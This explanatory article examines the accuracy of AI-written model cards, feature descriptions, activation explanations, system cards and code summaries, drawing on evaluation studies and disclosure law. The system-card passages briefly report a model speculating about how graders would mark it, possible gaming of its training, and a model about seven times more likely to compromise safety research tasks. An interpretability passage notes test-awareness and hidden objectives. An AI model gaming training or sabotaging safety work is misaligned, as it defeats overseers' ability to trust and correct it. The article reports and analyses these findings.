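# Reliability of AI-written documentation and explanations of other AI systems

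## What do AI systems write about other AI systems, and what would make it reliable?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, now write a good deal of the text that describes other AI models. Some of this text is documentation for people who want to use a model. Some of it comes from interpretability research, the field that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. The main kinds, with an example of each, are these:

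- A model card sets out what a model is for and how its developers built and tested it: "This model sorts English film reviews into positive and negative and is unsuitable for medical text."
- A summary of training code condenses the program that produced a model: "The script makes three passes over the data and keeps the version with the fewest errors on held-out examples."
- A feature description names whatever sets off one small component inside a model: "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge."
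- An account of a circuit traces the steps between a question and an answer: "The model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin."
- An activation put into words is an English rendering of a model's internal state at one point in a text, such as this one from a safety test of Claude, which appears in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026): "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

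### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages, because developers were releasing models with very little information about where they failed. People tended to discover the failures in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The card's nine sections cover the model's basic details, its intended use, the factors that may change its performance (groups of people, instruments, surroundings), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper also asked developers to report results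 by group and by combinations of groups, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people.

Many developers adopted the format, and NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a US government report, notes that they often cite that one paper as their guide. But there are far more models than people with time to document them. Hugging Face's public library of AI models holds over three million, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. In October 2022 it held 74,970 model repositories, and only 32,111 of them had a card, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). One member of that study's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, taking about 40 minutes each. At that rate, cards for three million models would take two million hours.

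Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, add that writing model cards is mentally demanding and that developers often give it low priority. They built MCTidy, which uses a language model to rearrange an existing card into the standard sections, and MCGenie, which uses one to write a new card from a model's files and the accompanying paper. CardGen, an earlier system described in *MetaGAI* (2026), also draws on repositories and papers. Before any of these tools, simpler software was already filling in parts of cards. Liang and colleagues traced 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections in their sample to template text from model-building tools.

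### Activations, neurons and features

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list. The list that a layer computes for one piece of text is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. Researchers used to work out by hand what individual neurons respond to. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the older GPT-2 and to score the explanations.

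Neurons proved hard to describe because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so interpretability researchers turned to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a pattern across the whole list of numbers, that researchers take to represent one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* compares a feature to a detector. For example, the input "I like cats" sets off the detector for words related to cats. Because the patterns can overlap, a model may have many more features than there are numbers in its lists.

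To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One half of the network converts an activation x into a strength fᵢ for each feature, and most of these strengths are zero. The other half rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ in those proportions, plus a constant b:

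x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The term before the plus sign is the error in the rebuilt activation. The rest is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards features that a person can understand. A person or a model names the features afterwards by looking at the passages on which each one is active and working out what they have in common.

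There are too many features for people to name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). One of those features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the naming in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their explainer model receives 40 short excerpts on which a feature of the target model is active and writes a phrase to cover them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features.

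A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains activations without a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into a short English text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for a rebuild no better than always guessing the average activation.

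A circuit is a set of features that act on one another to produce an answer. Šekrst and Geld recount how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of which features contributed to which showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento. Such a graph takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, so automation is attractive here too.

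Checking all this text takes as much work as writing it, and researchers often give that work to a model as well. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched a feature's proposed description, using roughly 1,000 activations per feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in NLA texts and decide which were true, and they acknowledge that it sometimes put claims in the wrong category. A published accuracy figure may therefore depend on one model's grading of what a second model wrote about a third.

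### Source support, test scores and faithfulness

A text has source support if each of its claims appears in, or follows from, the material it describes. Toma and colleagues tested MCTidy against this standard by splitting each original card into single facts (a median of 69 per card) and looking for each one in the rearranged version. Source support is useful, but a fully supported card can still be false if, for example, it repeats a paper that misreports a model's training data.

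Automatic tests measure how well a text can be used to predict or rebuild something, or how closely it resembles another text. A text can score well on these tests without being true. For a feature description, a typical test gives the description to a fresh model and counts how often that model can pick out the passages on which the feature is active. For an NLA, the score is the FVE. For a generated model card, it may be similarity in meaning to a human-written card.

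Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

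Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so for some input it will differ from what the model does. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests are all proxies with different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

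A description can meet some of these standards and fail others. In an invented example, an explainer receives forty messages that activate one feature of a shop's customer-service model. All forty ask for a refund, so the explainer writes, "Active when a customer asks for a refund." The description has source support because it fits the messages. It also gets a high score, because a second model given only the description can predict almost without error which messages in a new batch activate the feature. But the feature actually responds to order numbers. The shop's refund form requires an order number and its other forms do not, so refund requests and order numbers always occur together in the shop's messages. Removing the number from a refund request deactivates the feature, and adding one to a question about opening hours activates it. An engineer who turned the feature down to curb overgenerous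 refunds would instead damage the model's handling of order numbers.

### False claims, omissions and ways of checking

A text is confidently wrong where it makes a false claim without a hedge such as "possibly" or "the files do not settle this". The term describes only the wording, not whether the model that wrote the text has anything like confidence. In one of Anthropic's examples, an NLA text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to an input that contained no such words. That is also a confabulation, a specific and fluent claim that nothing in the source or the system supports. The two terms don't always apply together. A model that fills a gap in a card with the most common training method has confabulated even if the guess is right. If a card instead copies a mistake from a paper, it is confidently wrong but has not invented anything.

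Documentation can also fail by omission, even if everything it says is true. Toma and colleagues count "missing information", which appears only in the original card, separately from "extra information", which appears only in the new one. Human authors omit a great deal too. In the sample that Liang and colleagues studied, 74.3% of cards had something about training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. NTIA contrasts two cards from Meta. The LLaMA card gave a percentage breakdown of the training data by source, while the LLaMA 2 card mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".

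Readers can test a false claim because it is on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. A fixed template helps. For example, MCTidy instructs the model to write "Not available" under any heading for which the original card has no information. Feature descriptions have no such headings, so a reader of "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" can't tell that it leaves out the feature's weaker response to other monuments.

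The way to check a claim depends on what the claim is about. Some claims can be checked against a document: the size of a training set against the paper, the number of training passes against the code, a supposed quotation against the input text. Others require an experiment, in which someone runs or alters the system and observes the result. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims found in descriptions of neurons, that the neuron is active on all and only the text about some concept, and that it plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Running more text through the model can test the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention, like the swap of Texas for California. Šekrst and Geld concede that even that experiment leaves some doubt, because the features in the graph belonged to a substitute network that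 imitates the original model, and only the changed answer came from the original.

| Kind of text | How most of its claims can be checked | Claims that need something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Against documents: papers, files, earlier cards | Test results, which someone would have to reproduce |
| Summary of training code | Against the code | What a step did to the finished model, which takes an experiment |
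| Feature description | By experiment | What the excerpts contain, which a reader can look up |
| Account of a circuit | By experiment | Parts of the account that no one has yet turned into a prediction |
| Activation put into words | Against the input text, for claims about that text | Claims about what the model believes or intends, often with no known means of checking |

The last row holds the hardest cases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a case where an NLA writes about dogs when the input was a baking recipe. The post calls such a text implausible rather than false, because nobody can rule out that the model's computation had something to do with dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face the same difficulty in checking whether a model believes it is being tested, because "the model's true belief is unobservable". For indirect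 evidence, they changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely, and the NLA's references to testing generally rose and fell as they had predicted.

Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state which merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have risen and fallen in the same way. The evidence so far supports their reply, because the experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not whether that state is a belief. Šekrst and Geld see the same gap in the search for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where researchers can check their findings against a known answer only if they planted the behaviour in the model themselves.

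## How accurate are model cards written by language models?

Researchers can check most claims in a model card against papers and files, so they can count the errors in machine-written cards. These counts need a baseline, and human-written cards are the obvious choice.

### What people leave out

Liang and colleagues took their sample of 32,111 cards on October 1, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of the cards came from people or simple templates. The average card had 191 words. Only 14.4% of cards had a citation section, and 2.0% had anything on environmental impact. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were longer, at 521 words on average, but only 47% of them covered evaluation and 39% covered limitations.

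Many sections also lacked the content their headings described. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, they found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Since 15.4% of cards had such a section, about 4% of all cards reported results there. Warnings about improper uses appeared in 8.1% of the sections on use.

All these figures describe what the model cards contained. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect sections and did not check whether the contents were true, so their survey gives no human error rate to compare with a language model's.

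### CardGen and MetaGAI

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It collects 4,829 human-written model cards, with the corresponding papers and repository introductions, into a dataset called CardBench. Its system, CardGen, treats a card as a list of 31 questions. For each question, a language model picks the sections of the paper and repository most likely to help and writes a guess at the answer. CardGen then searches those sections for passages that resemble the guess, and a language model uses those passages to write the final answer.

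Human raters compared the human-written card for each of 50 models with seven versions, each produced by a different language model through CardGen. The scores are evidently average ranks, with 8 the best, since the eight scores on each measure add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8. Human-written cards narrowly came first on accuracy, with 6.66 against 6.56 for Claude 3 Opus and 6.04 for GPT-4. Llama 2 7B came last, with 1.84. On completeness, human-written cards came last, with 1.92 against 7.28 for Claude 3 Opus.

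Ranks show which card was more accurate, but not how many errors each one had. The near-tie is also more favourable to Claude 3 Opus than it looks, because generated cards were typically over 4,000 words long, and longer cards have more chances for error.

Accuracy varied with the question. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how well the retrieved passages supported each answer, including its own. GPT-4's answers scored 86% for summaries of test results, 64% for bias, risks and limitations, and 63% for direct uses of the model. Papers usually state their results outright, but a writer often has to infer the risks.

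*MetaGAI* tested newer models on a larger scale. It contains 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Language models also wrote the reference cards. One model marked the relevant passages, three small models each drafted a card, and a larger model merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. Two doctoral students rated a sample of 100 finished reference cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts.

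Ten models then wrote cards from the papers alone, and three LLM judges graded 500 of the results for each model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, got the best score for model cards, 4.55 out of 5. It filled in 79% of the fields completed in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 but filled in only 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.00 but filled in only 18%. The score for a card's text is therefore a poor guide to how complete the card is.

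The ranking is shaky, partly because the winning model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards and one of the three judges belongs to the same model family, Qwen. The judges also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in the pattern of scores and 0 means none, agreement was 0.54 between the Qwen and Llama judges, but only 0.10 between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Llama and 0.23 between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen. Agreement between the two doctoral students was 0.44, so the judges may have disagreed partly because quality in a model card is hard to define.

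Agreement between models can also mislead readers into thinking the text has been confirmed. The three drafting models wrote very similar text under "Ethical Considerations", with an average similarity of 0.85. *MetaGAI* attributes this to the models all using much the same placeholder text when the sources had nothing on ethics.

### MCTidy: rearranging a card without changing it

Toma and colleagues checked their cards in much finer detail. They started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept 48 English-language cards, each from a different organisation and with at least 1,000 words of description. MCTidy, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had to move each card's contents into a standard template without adding anything. This is about the easiest task for a documentation tool, because the right answer is already written on a single source page.

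MCTidy kept a median of 93.8% of the facts in a card and lost 4.5% completely. Six cards lost nothing, but the worst kept only 47.9%. Some losses did no harm, such as "see the section below" when that section had moved. Others would matter to users, such as the advice in the card for MARS5-TTS, a speech synthesis model, to add commas where they wanted pauses. MCTidy put material under the wrong heading in 28 of 1,440 subsections.

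The reviewers corrected unsupported or misread content in 147 of the 1,440 subsections (10.2%). Errors were most common under "Primary intended users" and "Ethical Considerations", each of which needed correction in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy tended to widen the list of intended users, for example to "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" where the original named only some of these groups or none. Under "Ethical Considerations", it copied the template's instructions into ten cards as if they described the model. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a Chinese chatbot model, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original.

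MCTidy also invented reasons for the choice of training data in eight cards and for the choice of evaluation data in seven. It often attached remarks beginning "This implies" or "This suggests" to its inferences. No card needed corrections to its citation details.

Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because most were vague and few concerned technical facts. Little text needed correcting, with a median of about 1% of a card. But the affected sections are where a hospital or school would check whether a model is meant for users like them, so an invented list of intended users can do them more harm than a wrong layer count.

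The errors were also unevenly spread. Eleven of the 48 cards needed no correction, whereas only about two (4%) would have needed none if each subsection had independently had a 10.2% chance of needing correction. Some cards were evidently much harder for MCTidy than others, so a reviewer who finds one invented claim has reason to read the rest of that card more closely.

Running a tool several times on the same card does not reliably expose unsupported claims. Toma and colleagues ran MCTidy three times on each card and found a median similarity in meaning of 0.97 between the versions. They take this as a sign of dependability, but a tool that added the same unsupported audience every time would also score highly.

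### MCGenie: writing a card from a repository

MCGenie writes a new card, which is a harder task. Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards from the same 48 repositories and gave the remaining files, along with any associated paper, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the model to use only those files, cite a source for each piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not settle a point.

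A jury of language models then graded every subsection against the files. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three wrong subsections each, averaging 1.41.

Toma and colleagues sorted the errors by cause:

- About 60% were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting.
- About 23% were inferences that no source supported. One card attributed a language specialisation to a model on the strength of its name.
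- About 17% were citation problems, where the jury could not find the cited material or one of two cited sources contradicted the claim.

The percentages are based on only about two dozen errors, since two cases make up 8.5%. The experiment itself caused half of the citation problems, because the researchers had removed or shortened files that some jurors could not process.

Most of MCGenie's errors were claims that cited a real file but didn't match it. The citation makes such a claim look checked, and a reader who confirms only that the file exists will miss the error.

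Sources sometimes disagreed, so a card could make a claim that its cited source supported but that was false of the model. For example, MCGenie's card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 cited the Whisper paper for the claim that the model takes in sound divided into 80 frequency channels. The paper describes the original Whisper models. OpenAI changed the number for the later large-v3, whose configuration file specifies 128.

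The sources also differed on the vocabulary size of BLOOM, a multilingual language model. MCGenie gave it as 250,880 and cited both the configuration file, which has that number, and the paper, which has 250,680. The jury marked the subsection wrong because one of the citations did not support the claim. Toma and colleagues note that a fact can be correct even when its citation is not, so a subsection they count as wrong may contain a false statement or a true one with a bad reference.

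#### What the jury could miss

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each subsection, and GPT-5 settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the cards, so it was grading its own work. Some repositories were too large for the models to read in full, so the researchers showed them only the files that the card cited. For those repositories, the models could not detect when an uncited file contradicted a claim.

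Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand because, they explain, it would have required expert knowledge and a search through a great many files. In a related test, a different jury of models looked for misplaced content in MCTidy's cards. Two of the researchers reviewed the 38 subsections it flagged and rejected 10 as false alarms. False alarms make a tool look worse than it is, but the study has no similar figure for errors that a jury missed, so the true number of wrong subsections in MCGenie's cards could be higher or lower than reported.

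#### Blank sections and similar cards

The jury looked for wrong statements, and a card can avoid those by leaving sections blank. Across the 32 subsections that Toma and colleagues list, the generated cards had 530 blanks out of a possible 1,536, or about a third. The original cards had 512, so MCGenie left only slightly more blank than people did. The bigger difference was in which subsections it left blank:

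| Subsection | Blank in original cards (of 48) | Blank in MCGenie's cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the model | 0 | 9 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |

MCGenie was better at finding technical steps that the developers had left out of their cards. It was worse on instructions and warnings, probably because some of this information existed only in the card that the researchers had removed. For example, a developer's knowledge of how people misuse a model may never have been in the code or the paper.

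Papers mattered more than any other source. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, MCGenie left the model date blank in 23 cards and the reasons for choosing the training data blank in all 26. The new cards still had a median similarity in meaning of 0.91 to the versions written with the papers. A card can therefore lose many facts and still score above 0.9, so a score that high doesn't show that two cards contain the same facts. This casts doubt on one of the study's main results, that generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the originals.

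Measures of shared wording have a similar weakness. In *MetaGAI*, Mistral-Small-24B's dataset cards shared the most wording with the reference cards because it copied from the paper, but its quality score was among the lowest.

### From errors per section to errors per card

MCGenie's accuracy looks much better when measured by subsection than by card. Of the 48 cards, 22 (46%) contained an error. Those 22 averaged 1.41 wrong subsections each, or about 31 in total. Toma and colleagues count 34 subsections per card, which makes 1,632 in all, so about 1.9% of subsections were wrong.

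Both figures are correct, and a short calculation connects them. If each of n subsections has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that a whole card is free of errors is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.019 and n = 34, this comes to about 52%, close to the 54% that the jury found. (The study's tables list 32 subsections instead of 34, but the result is the same if both steps use 32.) MCGenie's errors, unlike MCTidy's, therefore seem to be scattered roughly at random. But 48 cards are too few to be sure, since the true share of error-free cards could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%.

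It is hard to produce documents that nobody needs to check. For 95% of 34-part cards to be free of errors, the error rate per subsection would have to fall from 1.9% to about 0.15%. At 1.9%, only about 15% of longer documents with a hundred parts would be free of errors.

The 1.9% figure includes blank subsections, which can hardly contain false claims. If all 31 wrong subsections were among the roughly 1,000 that MCGenie filled in, about 3% of the filled ones were wrong.

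### NVIDIA's generator and the loss of documentation

The 48 models in that study were popular and well documented. The chip maker NVIDIA has published figures on how its model card generator performs without documentation. The generator sorts the contents of a repository or an uploaded file into documentation, configuration files and code, retrieves relevant passages for each field, and has a language model fill in a template. It is supposed to write "not found" or "information not available" where it lacks evidence.

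NVIDIA evaluated its own generator and reports that it completed 91% of fields and that 76% of the completed fields were accurate. This means about 69% of all fields were correct, 22% were wrong and 9% were blank. Accuracy for the individual models in NVIDIA's table is higher, ranging from about 80% for other companies' models to 92% for NVIDIA's own Nemotron Nano 8B. The table covers only the main part of the card. Lower accuracy in the four supplementary parts, on bias, explainability, privacy and safety, might explain the difference, but NVIDIA does not give separate figures for them.

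An error rate of 24% among completed fields is about eight times MCGenie's 3%. The tools may not differ that much in quality, since NVIDIA used different repositories, scored individual fields against the source documentation, and does not explain who or what did the scoring. The gap still shows how much a published accuracy figure depends on which repositories are chosen and how the output is marked.

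NVIDIA then deleted all PDF, Markdown and text files from the repositories of five models and ran the generator on what remained. Completion fell to 61%. Accuracy was 28%, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 76% because the new measure was stricter and counted only fields whose answers NVIDIA could verify. Even if the 28% counts "not found" as an error, and the generator filled in verifiable fields as often as the others, only 28 of every 61 answers it gave were correct, which is less than half.

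NVIDIA's own numbers are hard to reconcile with its claim that the generator "doesn't compensate by guessing". A tool that filled in a field only when it had good evidence would have left many more fields blank once the documentation was gone. The instruction to write "not found" probably prevents some inventions, but evidently not all of them.

This matters because the models that most need an automatic card have the least documentation. MCGenie's results come from repositories for which a person had already written a decent card. For a repository that contains only code, the NVIDIA test is a better guide.

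### System cards from the large developers

Large AI companies release their most capable models with much longer documents, often called system cards. No major developer is publicly known to have had a language model draft one, though Anthropic has used a model to check one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an experiment with its section on alignment, which covers unwanted behaviour such as deception and hidden goals. Anthropic gave a near-final draft to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, along with access to many of the company's internal message channels. It asked the model to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns, and to write a short verdict for publication.

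Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and reported "no false statements", but listed several weaknesses. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's growing habit of speculating about how graders would mark its work had not affected its outward behaviour. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. It also recommended that staff confirm one claim about training records against the model version Anthropic was about to release. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

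The check was useful because few outsiders could compare a system card with employees' internal discussions. But Mythos Preview checked the card only against those discussions, so a card that repeated a misunderstanding among the staff would have passed. The company that published the card also developed Mythos Preview.

Such a review can go wrong when the model draws on an earlier one. In an earlier attempt, the model found its own review of the previous system card among the company's messages and produced a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid past reviews. If nobody had noticed, readers would have seen a second favourable verdict that took much of its content from the first.

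System cards contain ordinary mistakes too. A day after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. Two days after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. Anthropic lists these changes at the front of each card but doesn't explain how the mistakes arose. Like the mistakes the jury found in MCGenie's cards, they are specific details that don't match their sources.

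#### What an outsider can verify

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how much of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card outsiders could check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that they cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that the company does not offer to the public. CAISS found similar practices in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and it credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with competitors and about test material that had leaked into training data.

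CAISS also criticised the card's emphasis. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the card but, CAISS argues, gave it little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The card's executive summary partly supports this complaint, because its paragraph on alignment describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and omits the sevenfold increase. The complaint is weaker for another decline that CAISS lists, in the handling of self-harm, because the same summary mentions "some regressions".

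A card can mislead readers through the order of its claims even if every sentence is true. The tests of MCTidy and MCGenie would not detect this, because they compare each claim with its sources separately and ignore the order.

Cards can also go out of date quickly. CAISS objected to a safeguard in the Fable 5 release that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notifying users. Within two days of publication, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send those requests to an older model and revised the card to match. Saved copies of the first version, which had been accurate when published, were then outdated.

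### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some errors in these documents a legal matter. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Providers must also supply information to companies that build on their models. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so the requirements don't apply to most models on Hugging Face.

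Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a regulator's request. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, Article 13 will require complete, correct and clear instructions for use once the rules for those systems apply.

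California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report with each new model. A system card can serve as that report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers also may not misrepresent how well they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

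Neither law has a separate standard for machine-written text, so a developer that publishes a model's draft is as responsible for it as for text it wrote itself. Under SB 53, a wrong vocabulary size would carry no penalty. Invented safety practices, like those MCTidy added to the DeepSeek card, could be a violation if they concerned catastrophic risk and came from a covered developer. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it does not specify whether publishing a model's draft without checking it is reasonable.

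## How accurate are AI-written summaries of training code?

When a model has no documentation, as in NVIDIA's test, its card has to be written from its training code. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also use assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code to understand and review programs. Training code is hard to summarise because no single file determines what happens when it runs.

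### What a summary has to put together

A training pipeline is the set of programs and settings that turns raw data into a finished model. It usually has these parts:

- Data filtering removes examples that the developers do not want, such as duplicates.
- A configuration file lists settings, such as the number of passes over the data.
- Defaults in the code supply any setting that the configuration file leaves out.
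- Overrides, often in the script that launches the program, replace settings from the file or the code.
- The training loop feeds examples to the model in batches and adjusts the model as it goes.
- Evaluation measures the model's performance on examples kept out of training.

One setting can appear in three places with three different values, and a summariser that reads the files separately may pick the wrong one. Some settings may not be in the repository, such as when an engineer types the number of processors into a command that nobody saves.

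In an invented example, a company trains a model on 1,024,000 customer messages. The configuration file sets a batch size of 8 with 4 accumulation steps, makes three passes over the data, and turns off duplicate removal. A comment in the training loop lists a learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each update, of 0.0003. The launch script sets the learning rate to 0.0001 and starts the program on 16 processors.

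Each processor works through 8 messages at a time and does this 4 times before the program pools the results and updates the model. The number of messages that contribute to each update, called the effective batch size, is:

8 messages × 16 processors × 4 steps = 512

A language model that never connected these files might write the following summary:

| Sentence in the summary | Apparent source | What happens in the run |
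|---|---|---|
| "The pipeline removes duplicate messages." | The filtering code | It keeps them, because the configuration file switches removal off |
| "It trains with a batch size of 8." | The configuration file | Each update uses 512 messages |
| "The learning rate is 0.0003." | The comment | It is 0.0001 |
| "Training makes three passes over the data." | The configuration file | True |
| "This takes 384,000 updates." | Arithmetic with a batch size of 8 | It takes 6,000 |
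| "The pipeline keeps the version with the fewest errors on held-out messages." | The evaluation code | True |

Four of the six sentences describe the run incorrectly. Three of those match something in the repository, so a reviewer who checked each one against the obvious file would approve it. The fourth comes from a correct calculation that used the wrong number. The batch size is correct per processor, and an experienced reader might interpret it that way, but an engineer who repeated the run with a total batch size of 8 would update the model 64 times as often.

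Even a summary that combined all the files correctly would describe only what the program should do. If the run crashed after two passes, the evidence would be in the log.

### Errors in summaries of ordinary code

Bae and colleagues counted the errors that language models make when they summarise code in general. They took 100 Python and Java functions from popular repositories, choosing ones that rely on code elsewhere, and had three models summarise each function. Three people marked the inconsistencies, and the researchers counted those on which at least two agreed. The 300 summaries contained 384:

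| Type | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 35% | The summary misdescribes what the code does |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | The summary adds material that the code does not support or that has nothing to do with it |
| Type | 15% | The summary gives the wrong kind of data, such as a package's name where the function returns the package itself |
| Name | 14% | The summary misnames something, such as "should_exclude" for a function called "should_remove" |
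| Other | 3% | Mostly repetition |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did best, with 93 inconsistencies in its 100 summaries. Some of these were harmless. The study's category of irrelevant context, for example, includes an accurate but unnecessary explanation of the UTC time standard. Excluding irrelevant context and minor problems, GPT-4o-mini still made 53 errors about names, types or functionality. All three models tested, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current models probably make fewer errors.

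Functionality errors often arose because the model ignored or misread code that the function relied on, as in the batch-size example. ReFEree, Bae and colleagues' checking tool, therefore looks up that code first. It then splits the summary into sentences and asks a language model to check each one for each of the four main types of error.

ReFEree was tested on 2,055 summaries that ChatGPT wrote with at least one deliberate error in each, because ordinary summaries contained too few errors of some types. The test set therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary summaries contain errors. ReFEree's labels for single sentences matched the human-reviewed labels about 93% of the time. Its scores for whole summaries followed human ratings much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, where 1 is a perfect match. One likely reason is that ReFEree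 counts every type of error equally, whereas the human raters seemed to care less about wrong names than about wrong functionality.

Those correlations were still higher than those of all 13 rival methods. When the researchers withheld the related definitions, ReFEree's correlation on Python fell to 0.40, about the same as the best rival's. But the tool follows links between pieces of Python or Java code, so it would probably miss a learning rate set in a launch script.

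#### Omission and invention

ReFEree checks summaries for false statements but not omissions. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 summarise 80 Mozilla bug reports under three headings: how to reproduce the bug, what happened, and what should have happened. Three of the researchers labelled the results and found missing information in 47.9% and fabricated content in 12.3%.

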